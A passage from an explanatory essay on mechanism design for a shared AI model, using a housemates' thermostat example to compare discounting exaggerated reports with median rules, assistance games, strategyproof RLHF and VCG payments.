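LeGrand and Cytron tested which of these versions came closest to the plain average, using critics' ratings of 4,581 films on the review site Metacritic. The best version they found had simulated votes from about −0.84 to 1.90, and its results typically differed from the average by 0.032, or about three points on a scale of 100. A site like Metacritic could therefore remove the reward for exaggeration with little loss of accuracy, if it wants the plain average of honest ratings. LeGrand and Cytron acknowledge that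 the comparison assumes the critics were honest, and they expect the best range to differ for other kinds of data.

Moulin's family leaves out some strategyproof rules if housemates care only about the distance from their ideal temperature, so that they dislike being too warm exactly as much as being too cool. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that some rules with sudden jumps are also strategyproof in this case. Suppose a faulty boiler cannot hold any temperature between 20 and 22, so the assistant rounds the median to the nearer of the two. Someone who wants 20.9 prefers 20 to 22 if only distance matters to her. If she hates the cold more than the heat, she might prefer 22, and she could get it by asking for 21.1 when her report is the median.

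### Who does the exaggerating

A discounting assistant and LeGrand and Cytron's system both rely on a model of how a self-interested person would exaggerate, but they adjust the third housemate's report in opposite directions. The discounting assistant expects her to ask for 29 on the unlimited dial and lowers her report to 23. LeGrand and Cytron's system expects her to say 23 on the limited dial and raises her report to 25.

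To undo exaggeration, the assistant needs to know what the user believed, how far ahead she thought and how much she minds lying. If it instead exaggerates on her behalf, it chooses the strategy itself, so it needs only the reports and the rule. She then loses nothing by being honest, and the assistant doesn't need to estimate how many other users are honest.

The system doesn't protect people from their own mistakes, though. Suppose the middle housemate learned with the old averaging assistant that he gets 21 degrees by asking for 23, and he still asks for 23. The median of 18, 23, 23, 18.33 and 21.67 is 21.67, so the temperature ends up two-thirds of a degree higher than he wants. Users have to know and believe that the rule has changed.

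The assistant must also ignore some of what it learns. Once the housemates have honestly reported 18, 21 and 23, it knows that the average is 20.67, but the rule requires it to set 21. If it used the average instead, it would be a credulous assistant again, and the housemates would have a reason to exaggerate.

### Where no safe rule exists

Median rules work because temperatures lie on a line and preferences over them are single-peaked, so someone whose favourite is 23 will not prefer 18 to 21. Restaurants have no such order. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies when there are at least three options, people may rank them in any order, and every option can win. Under those conditions, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular person always gets her favourite.

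Choosing the option with the highest median rating does not make honesty safe. LeGrand gives an example with three voters and three options, which are restaurants in this version.

| | Thai | Pizza | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| First housemate | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Middle housemate | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Third housemate | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Pizza wins, but if the first housemate lowers his rating for it to 0.5, its median falls to 0.5 and his favourite, the Thai restaurant, wins instead. Taking the median makes honesty safe when the group is settling a single number, but here he cares which of three medians is highest.

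The theorem also applies to declared-strategy voting, so when such a system chooses among separate options, it cannot guarantee that honesty is always a voter's best strategy. LeGrand proves that for one such system, finding a successful lie is computationally hard in general, but this is weak protection because a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in most of the cases people meet. The theorem leaves more room for rules that are only incentive-compatible, because honesty then has to be best only on average, given what people expect of one another. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, negative results like this one led economists to turn to such rules.

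Decisions with more than one dimension cause a similar problem. Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that if the outcome can vary in two or more dimensions and people may have any single-peaked preferences over it, the only strategyproof rules are again dictatorships. Suppose the assistant controls humidity as well as temperature and takes the median report for each. The third housemate likes 23 degrees with dry air best, but in humid air she would prefer 21. If the others' reports make the air humid whatever she says and let her set the temperature anywhere from 20 to 24, she does better to report 21 than 23.

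Separate medians are still safe if her favourite temperature doesn't depend on the humidity. LeGrand and Cytron make this exception for their own system, but warn that it may not extend to dividing a fixed budget. For example, if three people want to split a budget between three projects as 60–40–0, 0–60–40 and 40–0–60 per cent, the median for each project is 40 per cent, and the medians add up to 120 per cent.

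Another way to extend the median is to choose the point with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports. Under this rule, people gain nothing by exaggerating in the plain sense, because moving a report directly away from the outcome doesn't change the outcome. LeGrand and Cytron note that people can still gain from other lies, so an assistant could remove the reward for exaggerating and still leave people a reason to misreport.

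Making honesty safe has a drawback even when there is only one setting to choose. A median rule takes into account which side of the outcome a person is on, but not how far away she is. If the third housemate wanted 25 instead of 23, the average preferred temperature would rise from 20.67 to 21.33, but the thermostat would stay at 21.

The rules also don't account for how strongly people feel. A housemate who falls ill in a cool room counts the same as one with a mild preference for warmth. The assistant could ask how strongly each of them feels, but a strategyproof rule could not use the answer, since anyone could claim to feel strongly. According to Novikov, if the possible outcomes of a strategyproof rule form an unbroken interval, the rule can depend only on people's ideals. The assistant would no longer doubt the woman with poor circulation, but if she were in the third housemate's place,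 her honest request for 29 would have no more effect than a request for 22.

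## When does the revelation principle not settle the matter?

The revelation principle implies that a rule under which users can safely be honest can match anything a discounting assistant achieves. This holds if users are in equilibrium, the assistant keeps its word, lying itself has no downside for users, and the designer knows how preferences are distributed. Any of these assumptions can fail for a shared assistant, but only some of the failures give discounting an advantage.

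### When users misjudge the assistant or one another

Suppose all three housemates are at level 1 on the unlimited dial, so they exaggerate because they expect the assistant to average their requests. If the assistant instead divides each request's distance from 20 by three before averaging, it chooses 20.67, the average of their ideals. No rule under which honesty is an equilibrium can choose the average for every set of ideals, so discounting does better here. It works because the housemates are wrong about the rule, whereas the revelation principle assumes they know it.

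People who know the rule can still be wrong about each other. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, studies a buyer and a seller who each know what an object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £36. In a double auction, both name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

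In the standard equilibrium, a buyer with value V offers 2V/3 + 3 and a seller with value C asks for 2C/3 + 9, so they trade only if the buyer values the object at least £9 more than the seller does. Crawford's level-0 traders name prices at random. A level-1 buyer expects a random price, so she underestimates what sellers will ask for and offers only 2V/3. A level-1 seller likewise overestimates what buyers will offer and asks for 2C/3 + 12. Level-2 traders expect these tough offers and are more generous than equilibrium traders. The buyer offers 2V/3 + 4 and the seller asks for 2C/3 + 8.

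The table shows how often a randomly chosen pair trades, and what share of the possible gains from trade they obtain.

| Traders and rule | Smallest difference in value that leads to trade | Chance of trade | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, double auction | £18 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Equilibrium, double auction | £9 | 28% | 84% |
| Level 2, double auction | £6 | 35% | 93% |
| Any level, best honest rule | £9 | 28% | 84% |

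The honest rule in the last row produces the same trades as the equilibrium of the double auction. Crawford shows that it also works for level-k traders when values are evenly spread. A level-1 trader expects random reports, which in this case have the same distribution as honest ones, so her belief is accurate and honesty is her best response. The honest rule more than doubles the trade between level-1 traders, but level-2 traders do better in the double auction, so a designer who knew that everyone was at level 2 would keep the double auction and take advantage of their mistaken beliefs.

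A designer who cannot observe levels has fewer options. Crawford finds that if several levels are present and values are not evenly spread, the best honest rule is almost always a fixed price that both sides can take or leave. Neither side gains by lying about whether they accept the price, whatever they believe about the other side. If values are close to evenly spread, a fixed price of £18 leads to trade about 25 per cent of the time and secures about 75 per cent of the possible gains. The median rule for the thermostat has the same advantage, because a housemate can see that honesty is safe without predicting what the others will do.

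### What changes when levels are mixed

In *Level-k Mechanism Design*, De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2016) seem to contradict Crawford's conclusion. They require a rule to produce the same outcome for given preferences whatever mixture of levels the users have, up to some maximum of at least 2. They prove that any outcome a rule can deliver in this way must satisfy a slightly stricter form of the usual incentive constraints, so an honest-reporting rule could also deliver it.

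A small example shows why the mixture matters. Suppose the assistant announces that each housemate may tick a box next to her requested temperature. If exactly one person ticks the box, the assistant sets the thermostat to that person's request. Otherwise, it averages the three requests. Level-0 housemates report honestly and leave the box empty.

A level-1 housemate expects to be the only one who ticks the box, so she ticks it and asks for exactly what she wants. If all three are at level 1, they all tick it and ask for 18, 21 and 23, and the assistant sets 20.67. Each understands the rule but wrongly expects the others to leave the box unticked.

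Now suppose the third housemate is at level 2. She expects the others to tick the box, so she knows the assistant will average the requests. She asks for 29, and the temperature goes to 22.67.

A more sophisticated announced rule would not solve this, for much the same reason that no equilibrium reveals everyone's ideal when lying carries no penalty. Suppose some rule set the average of the true ideals for every mixture of levels 1 and 2. A level-2 housemate who wants 23 would expect it to work for the other two, whom she takes to be at level 1. She would gain by sending the message of a level-2 housemate who wants 29, so the rule would fail.

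This argument does not depend on what level-0 users do, so changing that anchor cannot make the rule work. But the anchor affects which honest rules work in practice. If level-0 users are honest and honesty is each person's only best response to honesty, then users at every higher level are honest too. If level-0 users choose at random, a rule that makes honesty an equilibrium may still give level-1 users a reason to lie. De Clippel and colleagues can often fix this problem with a more complicated rule, but they warn that people may adopt a different anchor under such a rule.

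*Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (Rubbini, 2023) explains why the two results differ. Level-1 users respond to level-0 behaviour, which may exist only in their imagination. If everyone is at level 1, their incentives depend on situations that never occur, and the designer can promise them anything in those situations. If levels are mixed, level-2 users respond to level-1 behaviour that real users display. The paper proves that the usual incentive constraints return if each user, whatever her preferences, would have no reason to imitate someone with different preferences in at least one pattern of behaviour that can really occur. Mixed levels meet this condition, but some other models of mistaken reasoning do not, including one in which people underestimate how much others' actions reflect their private information.

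Real groups contain people at different levels of reasoning, so a discounting assistant can rarely count on the advantage it has when everyone is at level 1. It could still gain by accepting different outcomes for people who want the same thing but reason to different depths. De Clippel and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify, since a person's depth of reasoning does not change what she wants.

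### A table that gives each side false hope

Outcomes that vary by level are less of a problem if the designer is indifferent between them. Kneeland (2017), in *Mechanism design with level-k types*, gives an example in which the designer wants people to trade whenever they should, but does not mind at what price.

A buyer values an object at £3 or £7, and a seller values it at £2 or £6. The four combinations are equally likely, and each person knows only their own value. They should trade unless the buyer's value is £3 and the seller's is £6.

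No honest rule can achieve this if neither side may ever lose money. The most promising candidate sets a price of £3 when the buyer reports £3, and £6 when the seller reports £6. Let p be the price when the buyer reports £7 and the seller £2. An honest £7 buyer expects a profit of (7 − p)/2 + (7 − 6)/2, but she can claim a value of £3 and expect (7 − 3)/2. She will report honestly only if p is at most £4. By the same reasoning, the £2 seller will report honestly only if p is at least £5, so no price keeps both honest.

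Kneeland's rule gives each side four messages. The £7 buyer can send 7A or 7B, the £2 seller can send 2A or 2B, and both sides have a spare message. Each cell shows the resulting price.

| | Seller sends spare | Seller sends 2A | Seller sends 2B | Seller sends 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer sends spare | £4.50 | £7 | £3 | no trade |
| Buyer sends 7A | £2 | £4.50 | £6 | £6 |
| Buyer sends 7B | £6 | £3 | £4.50 | £6 |
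| Buyer sends 3 | no trade | £3 | £3 | no trade |

A level-1 buyer with a value of £7 thinks the seller picks a message at random. She sends 7A because it gives her the highest expected profit, about £2.38. A level-2 buyer with the same value expects a level-1 seller, who sends 2A or 6. She sends 7B because she expects to pay £3 half the time and £6 the other half, for an average profit of £2.50. The £2 seller sends 2A at level 1 and 2B at level 2 for the same reasons. The £3 buyer and the £6 seller send 3 and 6 at both levels.

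Every pair that should trade therefore does, regardless of which of the two levels each person is at. When a level-2 buyer with a value of £7 meets a level-2 seller with a value of £2, the buyer expects to pay £3, the seller expects to receive £6, and the price is £4.50. An honest rule could not make both of them so optimistic, because their expectations have to be compatible in equilibrium.

This approach has limited use for the thermostat. The housemates care about the temperature itself, so the assistant has no equivalent of the price that it can vary freely. The approach might be more useful if the housemates also shared the heating bill and the assistant's goal did not depend on how they divided it.

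### When the assistant cannot bind itself

Users can safely be honest only if the assistant commits to its rule. For example, the assistant might use the honest rule that counts every ideal above 20 as 22.5. If the middle housemate reports 21, the assistant has a reason to break the rule and count his ideal as 21, because it wants the average of the true ideals. If he expects this, he will report 23 instead.

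He would still truthfully say "warmer" if he could say nothing more exact, because the assistant would then know too little to treat him differently. So without commitment, vague messages can lead to an outcome that honest, exact reports cannot, and the revelation principle fails. Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz showed in 2001 that a designer who cannot make binding promises to one informed person can still ask for the information directly, but that the person may sometimes have to lie to keep the designer from learning too much.

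*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2018) restores a version of the principle by treating what the designer learns as part of the rule. In the thermostat example, the middle housemate could give his exact ideal temperature to a separate program that passes only the word "warmer" to the assistant. The designer's problem then has an extra constraint, because the assistant must still prefer to carry out the rule after receiving that message.

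*Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good* (2019) traces the difficulty to time inconsistency, where the plan that is best beforehand stops being best later. For example, a seller who announces a high price has a reason to cut it once the keenest buyers have bought. Buyers who foresee the cut may wait.

Updates to an AI model create a similar problem, because a developer who promises that this month's version will use the median may not be able to guarantee that next month's version will too. Suppose the assistant stores the housemates' reports, and the third housemate knows that the other two asked for 18 and 21. If she asks for 30, the median is still 21 tonight. But if a later version averages the stored reports, it will set the temperature to 23, which is what she wants. Since exaggerating doesn't affect tonight's temperature, even a small chance of such an update is enough to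 justify it. If she didn't know the other reports, exaggerating would be risky, because her own report might be the median.

The update matters here because the assistant keeps the reports. If it deleted them each night, a future version could not use honest reports against the users who made them. The developer could also put the median calculation in fixed code outside the model, so that updating the model would not change the rule. Users would have to be able to trust both measures.

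Lack of commitment helps explain why an assistant would discount reports, but it does not make discounting better than committing to an honest rule. An assistant that could commit could promise to do whatever the discounting assistant does, so it would never have to do worse.

### When lying has a cost

The case for discounting is stronger when some lies are difficult or impossible to tell. Suppose the landlord offers a free heater to anyone whose ideal temperature is at least 23 degrees. All the housemates want the heater, but none can bring themselves to overstate their ideal by more than two degrees.

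An honest rule would have to give a heater to anyone who reports 23. The middle housemate, who wants 21, could then get one by reporting 23. A discounting assistant can require a report of 25 instead. The third housemate, who wants 23, reports 25 and gets the heater, but the middle housemate cannot exaggerate that far. The assistant makes the right decision for everyone only because it expects the third housemate to lie.

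The proof of the revelation principle fails here because having the assistant exaggerate for users changes who can pass for whom. When the third housemate has to report 25 herself, the two-degree limit prevents the middle housemate from copying her. If the assistant adds the two degrees for everyone, he only has to report 23, which he can do. The honest version would work if, whenever one person could pass for a second and the second could pass for a third, the first could also pass for the third. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont identified this condition in 1986 for lies that are either impossible or no burden to tell. Kephart and Conitzer (2021), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, extend such conditions to lies that are possible but burdensome. They also note that when the principle fails, some design problems that computers could otherwise solve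 quickly become computationally hard.

In the lying-cost model, discounting also gave the assistant information that an honest rule could not. The assistant recovered every ideal by subtracting a fixed amount from each report. An honest rule would have failed because a housemate could have raised their allowance with a tiny exaggeration that cost almost nothing. However, the housemates paid fines under discounting, so the more accurate estimates came at their expense.

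Other gains come from people who refuse to lie. Suppose a landlord pays tenants' heating costs, which are £10 a month for a warm room and £30 for a cold one, but he cannot inspect the rooms. To remove every reason to lie, he would have to pay every tenant £30. If he instead pays what tenants claim, and 60 of the 100 tenants with warm rooms are honest, the warm rooms cost him £1,800 instead of £3,000. The 40 dishonest tenants each receive £20 more than their heating costs, an excess that economists call a rent.

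Alger and Renault, in *Screening Ethics when Honest Agents Care about Fairness*, find the same pattern in a more general model. If honest people tell the truth under any contract, the employer or landlord has to leave a rent only to dishonest people. In the published version, from 2006, honest people tell the truth only if lying is rare enough under the contract. Alger and Renault show that even the slightest intolerance for lying then prevents the employer or landlord from leaving rents only to dishonest people, although some of the saving may remain.

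*Screening ethics when honest agents keep their word* (2006) examines people who are honest only if they have given their word beforehand. In its model, treating honest and dishonest people differently is worthwhile only if honesty and favourable circumstances are both likely. Otherwise, the designer does best with the standard contract, which assumes that anyone might lie. An assistant that expected only a few honest users would therefore have little reason to design its rule around them.

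### When the designer does not know what people want

The assistant needs some knowledge to exaggerate on users' behalf. In the honest version of averaging, it could subtract 40 from the total of the reports only because it knew what the housemates expected of one another. Suppose the same assistant is installed in a house where everyone likes the temperature two degrees higher. The ideals are 20, 23 and 25, and each housemate expects the others to average 22.

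Under a credulous assistant, these housemates ask for 16, 25 and 31 and get 24 degrees. The assistant does not need to know about the 22, because the housemates take it into account when they make their requests. The old honest version would add their ideals, subtract 40 and set 28 degrees. Honesty would no longer be an equilibrium unless the assistant learned that it should subtract 44 instead.

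*Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples* (2021) gives the general reason why the principle fails when one rule has to work for many unknown distributions. People's equilibrium strategies depend on the distribution, so a designer who doesn't know it cannot build those strategies into an honest rule.

The revelation gap measures how much performance is then lost by allowing only honest rules. In *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design*, Feng and Hartline (2018) compare the best performance that any rule can guarantee with the best that an honest rule can guarantee, when neither uses the distribution. For auctions that aim for the greatest total benefit among bidders with limited budgets, they prove that the ratio is at least 1.013 and at most e, or about 2.72. The best guarantee is therefore at least 1.3 per cent higher when rules need not be honest. The lower figure comes from comparing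 honest rules with an auction in which everyone pays their bid, including the losers.

The gap can be much larger. According to the survey *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026), no honest rule for trade between one buyer and one seller can offer a worthwhile guarantee if the designer doesn't know the distribution. A rule without honest reporting can let one of the two, chosen at random, propose a price, which makes use of what that person knows about the other. The survey also notes that defining the gap is complicated, because if users know the distribution, the designer might simply ask them for it. The assistant could ask each housemate what she expects the others to want, but it would then have to consider whether she had a reason to lie about that too.

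This failure of the principle doesn't favor a discounting assistant, which needs the same missing information. In the warmer house, it would measure distances from 20 degrees instead of 22 before dividing them, and would set 21.33 degrees. The right temperature is 22.67, so the discounting assistant would be as far off as the credulous one, in the opposite direction. Using the median requires no such information and would give 23 degrees.

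Small errors in the designer's model of people's beliefs matter less if people reason only a few steps ahead, as in level-k models. *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design* (de Clippel et al., 2021) proves that if a goal varies smoothly with people's information and is achievable with level-k users, some rule can also come close to it when the designer's model is slightly wrong. Requiring the same robustness in equilibrium rules out many more goals.

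### Which advantages would survive learning?

Gains that depend on users' mistakes are the most fragile. Crawford accepts that people learn to play an equilibrium once they have enough experience of similar games. Part of Crawford's reason for studying level-k users is that some rules have to work the first time.

The level-1 housemates may abandon their strategy even if they never learn that the assistant discounts their requests. The third asked for 29 because she expected that to bring the house to 23 degrees, but it is at 20.67. If she still thinks the assistant averages, she will conclude that the other two requests total 33, and ask for 36 next time. If she realises that it divides by three, she will ask for even more. Either way, she will exaggerate more, and a fixed correction will stop working.

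Kneeland's table is similarly vulnerable. A level-3 buyer with a value of £7 expects a level-2 seller, who sends 2B or 6. Her best choices are the spare message and 3, since either gets her a price of £3 from the £2 seller. With either, she fails to trade with the £6 seller, although she should. Kneeland proves that a larger table can handle any fixed number of levels, but the designer would have to know the maximum in advance.

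Vague messages can still help, because their benefit does not depend on a mistake. Experience could even make commitment more valuable, if users have seen earlier versions of the assistant break promises.

Advantages that depend on limits on lying last as long as those limits do. If the third housemate can overstate her ideal by only two degrees because the landlord checks her claims, practice will not help her or the middle housemate exaggerate more. If the limit comes from conscience, it may weaken once they notice that others exaggerate and get heaters, as Alger and Renault's work on conditional honesty suggests.

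The revelation gap depends on what both the designer and the users learn. Housemates who have lived together for a year know more about what the others want, which helps them respond well to a rule under which users don't report honestly. But an assistant with enough reliable evidence about the same people's ideals could estimate how those ideals are distributed and build that knowledge into a rule under which users do report honestly.

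## How does discounting compare with making exaggeration useless or costly?

A discounting assistant has to guess who is exaggerating and by how much, and its wrong guesses hurt honest users. An assistant can avoid guessing if exaggeration leaves users worse off or gains them nothing. Researchers have proposed several designs that aim for this, but each has drawbacks.

### Watching what people choose for themselves

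Suppose the assistant never asks the housemates what temperature they want. Instead, it records what each of them sets when home alone in the evening, and averages those settings when all three are home. The third housemate could mislead it by setting 29 degrees when she is alone, but then she would have to spend those evenings at that temperature.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study situations like this. An assistance game is a model in which a robot helps a person whose goals it does not know at first, and a multi-principal game has several such people. In the version they analyse, each person first acts for herself, and the robot then acts for the group. Each person tries to maximise

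β × (reward from her own choice) + (reward from the robot's choice),

where β is how much her own choice matters to her compared with the robot's.

Suppose each person makes a single choice and rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M. Someone who doesn't pick her best option loses at least 1 from her own choice, so her total falls by at least β, the weight on that reward. Misleading the robot can gain her at most M. If β is greater than M, she therefore does best to choose honestly, whatever the others do and whatever rule the robot follows. If rewards can be fractions, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best.

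The condition is strict because it has to cover every possible rule. Suppose the dial and the ideals are in whole degrees from 15 to 25, and a housemate's reward is 100 minus the squared distance from her ideal. M is then 100, so the condition requires more than 100 evenings alone for every shared one. If the housemates know that the assistant will take the average, four evenings alone are enough.

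On a dial that accepts any temperature, γ can be as small as you like, so no value of β meets the condition, but even a modest β removes most of the exaggeration. If discomfort grows with the square of the distance and the third housemate expects the others' settings to total 40, her best setting when alone is 23 + 6/(9β + 1). This is 29 if evenings alone don't matter to her, and 23.6 if they matter as much as shared ones. The assistant can therefore believe the woman with poor circulation when she sets 29, because someone who wanted 23 would not set it that high.

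Votes become more honest in the same way. Suppose the three housemates vote on three restaurants, the one with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties. Each housemate's values for the restaurants add up to 1. If one housemate's second and third choices each get a vote from the others, her honest vote produces a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. Voting for her second choice would make it win, so she gains by lying if she values it at more than 1/3. This is true of a third of all possible sets of values. Now suppose she also has to eat alone at whichever restaurant she votes for. She then gains by lying only if twice the value of her second choice exceeds the value of her first choice plus 1/3. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that this is true of only a ninth of all possible sets of values.

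Fickinger and colleagues give Microsoft's Tay as an example of what happens when users face no consequences for their input. Tay was a Twitter chatbot that learned from its users in 2016, and pranksters got it to make racist comments in less than a day. They argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where abusive posts could have consequences for the people who wrote them.

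Repetition also helps. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) let each person choose many times before the robot makes one decision. The robot treats each person's most frequent choice as her vote. Suppose someone's favourite option is worth 10 to her and the next best is worth 8. Each dishonest choice loses her at least 2, and she has to choose dishonestly at least half the time to change her vote, so over T turns she loses at least T. The robot's decision is worth at most 10 to her, so after more than ten turns she loses more by lying than she could gain.

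The drawback is that people's choices show their favourites but not how they feel about the alternatives. Suppose one housemate values three restaurants at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle restaurant has the highest total, but neither housemate would choose it alone. The thermostat assistant avoids this problem only because it assumes that everyone's discomfort grows in the same way as the temperature moves away from the one they prefer. Fickinger and colleagues also propose a scheme that rewards people only for options they have not chosen before, so that they reveal a full ranking. Even a full ranking doesn't show how strong the preferences are, and in the worst case the scheme falls further short of the highest possible total as the number of options grows.

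The approach also only works if users sometimes make the same kind of decision alone, where the assistant can observe their choices. Housemates can do this on evenings when only one of them is home, but a team choosing a launch date has no equivalent.

### Taking medians when a model learns from many people

A median makes exaggeration useless when a group is choosing a single number, but a language model's answers differ in many ways at once. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines how far the idea extends. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the training on people's ratings described earlier. Here the raters, called labellers, compare pairs of answers, and the paper assumes that each labeller values an answer by multiplying each of its features by a personal weight and adding up the results.

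Suppose one labeller cares only about accuracy and another only about humour. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on humour. If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total value of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first labeller pretends to dislike humour as much as she likes accuracy, A's total appears to be 0.5, so B wins and she gains 0.25.

One strategic labeller can do much more harm than this. Suppose the other labellers care only about accuracy and together value an accurate answer at almost 1. The strategic labeller values a different answer at 0.01, and nobody else values it at all. His answer is also full of bullet points, which no labeller cares about. If he claims to love bullet points, his answer can win, and the total value falls from almost 1 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that an existing training method, Pessimistic Social Welfare,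 can fail in this way however much data it has.

Complete protection against lying also limits the total value a method can guarantee. A proof based on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest possible total value. The theorem rules out almost every strategyproof method except dictatorship, in which one labeller chooses the answer. Suppose one of ten labellers is the dictator and values answer A at 1 and answer B at slightly less, while the other nine value B at 1 and A at almost nothing. The dictator chooses A, for a total of about 1, when B would have given about 10.

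To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can adjust each feature independently between fixed limits, so it can become funnier without becoming less accurate. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), uses each labeller's comparisons to estimate the weight she gives each feature, with a margin of error. It then takes the median weight for each feature across labellers. It scores each possible model by its worst case across all the medians that the margins of error allow, and chooses the model with the best score.

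Under their assumption, the model's behaviour depends on whether each median is positive or negative. If the median weight on humour is clearly positive, the model becomes as funny as it can, and if it is clearly negative, the model drops the jokes. A labeller who likes humour gains nothing by claiming to dislike it. Claiming to love it does no harm, and may help the group by making it less likely that random errors in the data hide whether she likes it. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to correct for exaggeration.

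Some incentive to lie remains because the algorithm has to estimate the weights. The bound on what a labeller can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. This requires her comparisons to cover the range of possible answers well. The bound on the group's loss is of the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where d is the number of features, k the number of labellers and n the number of comparisons each one makes. Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of labellers doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

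The first term covers the difference between the median weight and the average weight. In the proof, this difference disappears in large groups, but that only happens if views are spread evenly around the average. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers give humour a weight of −1 and 40 per cent give it a weight of 2. The average is 0.2 and the median is −1, however many labellers there are. The algorithm would remove the humour even though more of it would raise the total value. The median rule for the thermostat has the same weakness.

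### Charging people for their influence

If the assistant can charge people money, it can set the thermostat to the average of their ideal temperatures, 20.67, and still ensure that no one loses by being honest. The standard method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each person for the loss their presence causes the others.

Suppose that for each housemate, being d degrees from their ideal temperature is as bad as losing d² pounds. Without the third housemate, the assistant would set 19.5 degrees for the other two, whose discomfort would total £4.50. With her, it sets 20.67 degrees and their discomfort rises to £7.22, so she pays the £2.72 difference. By the same calculation, the first housemate pays £3.56 and the middle one pays 6p.

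If the third housemate asks for 29, the temperature rises to 22.67. This is worth £5.33 to her, but her payment rises by £17.33. No other lie helps her either, because her discomfort plus her payment always equals the whole house's discomfort minus an amount she cannot influence. The assistant minimises the house's discomfort assuming the reports are true, so she does best by reporting truthfully.

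Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, study payments that encourage honest reports when a company trains one language model for several groups, such as the departments of a business. Each group reports its preferences and its number of members. The company maximises the members' total value, minus a penalty for changing the original model too much. Without payments, a group that sees some value in every answer, but values them unequally, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite. A version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment makes honesty best for every group, whatever the others report. For a broad class of training rules, any other payment that does so can differ from this one only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report.

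The result also roughly holds when the company makes small errors. If its estimate of each preference score is off by at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying about its preferences. Sun and colleagues tested the mechanism with Llama-2 7B, a small and now old model. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. A group could get a model it preferred by overstating its size or playing down what the other group liked, but the payment cancelled the gain. The groups were simulated, and the tests covered only these two simple strategies.

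To calculate what each group owes, the company must know what model it would have trained without that group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest instead using versions of the model saved during the main run, which takes little extra computation but weakens the guarantee of honesty. The company could also stop the extra runs early, which preserves honesty but may leave the company owing money to some groups.

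VCG normally requires people to put a price on each outcome, but few people can say what a degree of warmth is worth to them. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) instead ask people to compare pairs of options and estimate the prices from their answers. In their case study, a power company pays households to adjust their heating and cooling when the grid is short of electricity. The bound on what a household can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons.

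In a simulation, households misstated their costs over 1,000 comparisons each. Lying gained a household up to 0.22 units of utility when the company simply paid households what they appeared to be asking for, but no more than 0.03 under VCG. However, few people would answer 1,000 questions about the temperature of their living room.

Payments also suit a household badly because the £6.33 that the three housemates pay in total has to go to someone outside the household. If they shared it equally, the third housemate could increase her share by exaggerating, because her report also affects what the others pay. If she knew that the others had asked for 18 and 21, her best request would rise from 23 to 24.75. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that payments under VCG may not balance.

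How much people will pay also depends on how much money they have. If the third housemate would pay three times as much as the others to avoid the same discomfort, the temperature rises to 21.6. The assistant cannot tell whether she suffers more or is richer. In a team, people might be spending their employer's money, and then the charge would hardly deter them.

The woman with poor circulation would finally be believed, but she would pay heavily for it. If she replaced the third housemate, who owes £2.72 each time, and honestly asked for 29, she would owe £20.06 each time.

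### Limiting how often people can make each claim

A group that makes many decisions together can limit exaggeration without using payments. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) proposes requiring each person, over a series of similar decisions, to report each possible preference as often as people are expected to hold it.

Suppose the housemates' wishes vary from day to day. On any evening, each is equally likely to care strongly or only mildly about the temperature, and the assistant gives strong wishes more weight. Without a limit, everyone would claim to care strongly every evening. If each may do so on only half the evenings, a housemate who makes a false claim on a mild evening has one fewer to use later. She does best to save her claims for the evenings that matter most to her, so the assistant can learn from them how strongly she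 feels.

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of independent decisions grows, the losses from people's incentives to lie become negligible. They also show that all equilibria of the method approach the intended result, and that groups cannot manipulate it by coordinating their reports.

Over a short series, the budget can force honest people to lie. A housemate has a strong preference on exactly two of four evenings only 37.5 per cent of the time, so to match her budget she has to misreport at least 19 per cent of evenings on average. Over 100 evenings, this falls to about 4 per cent.

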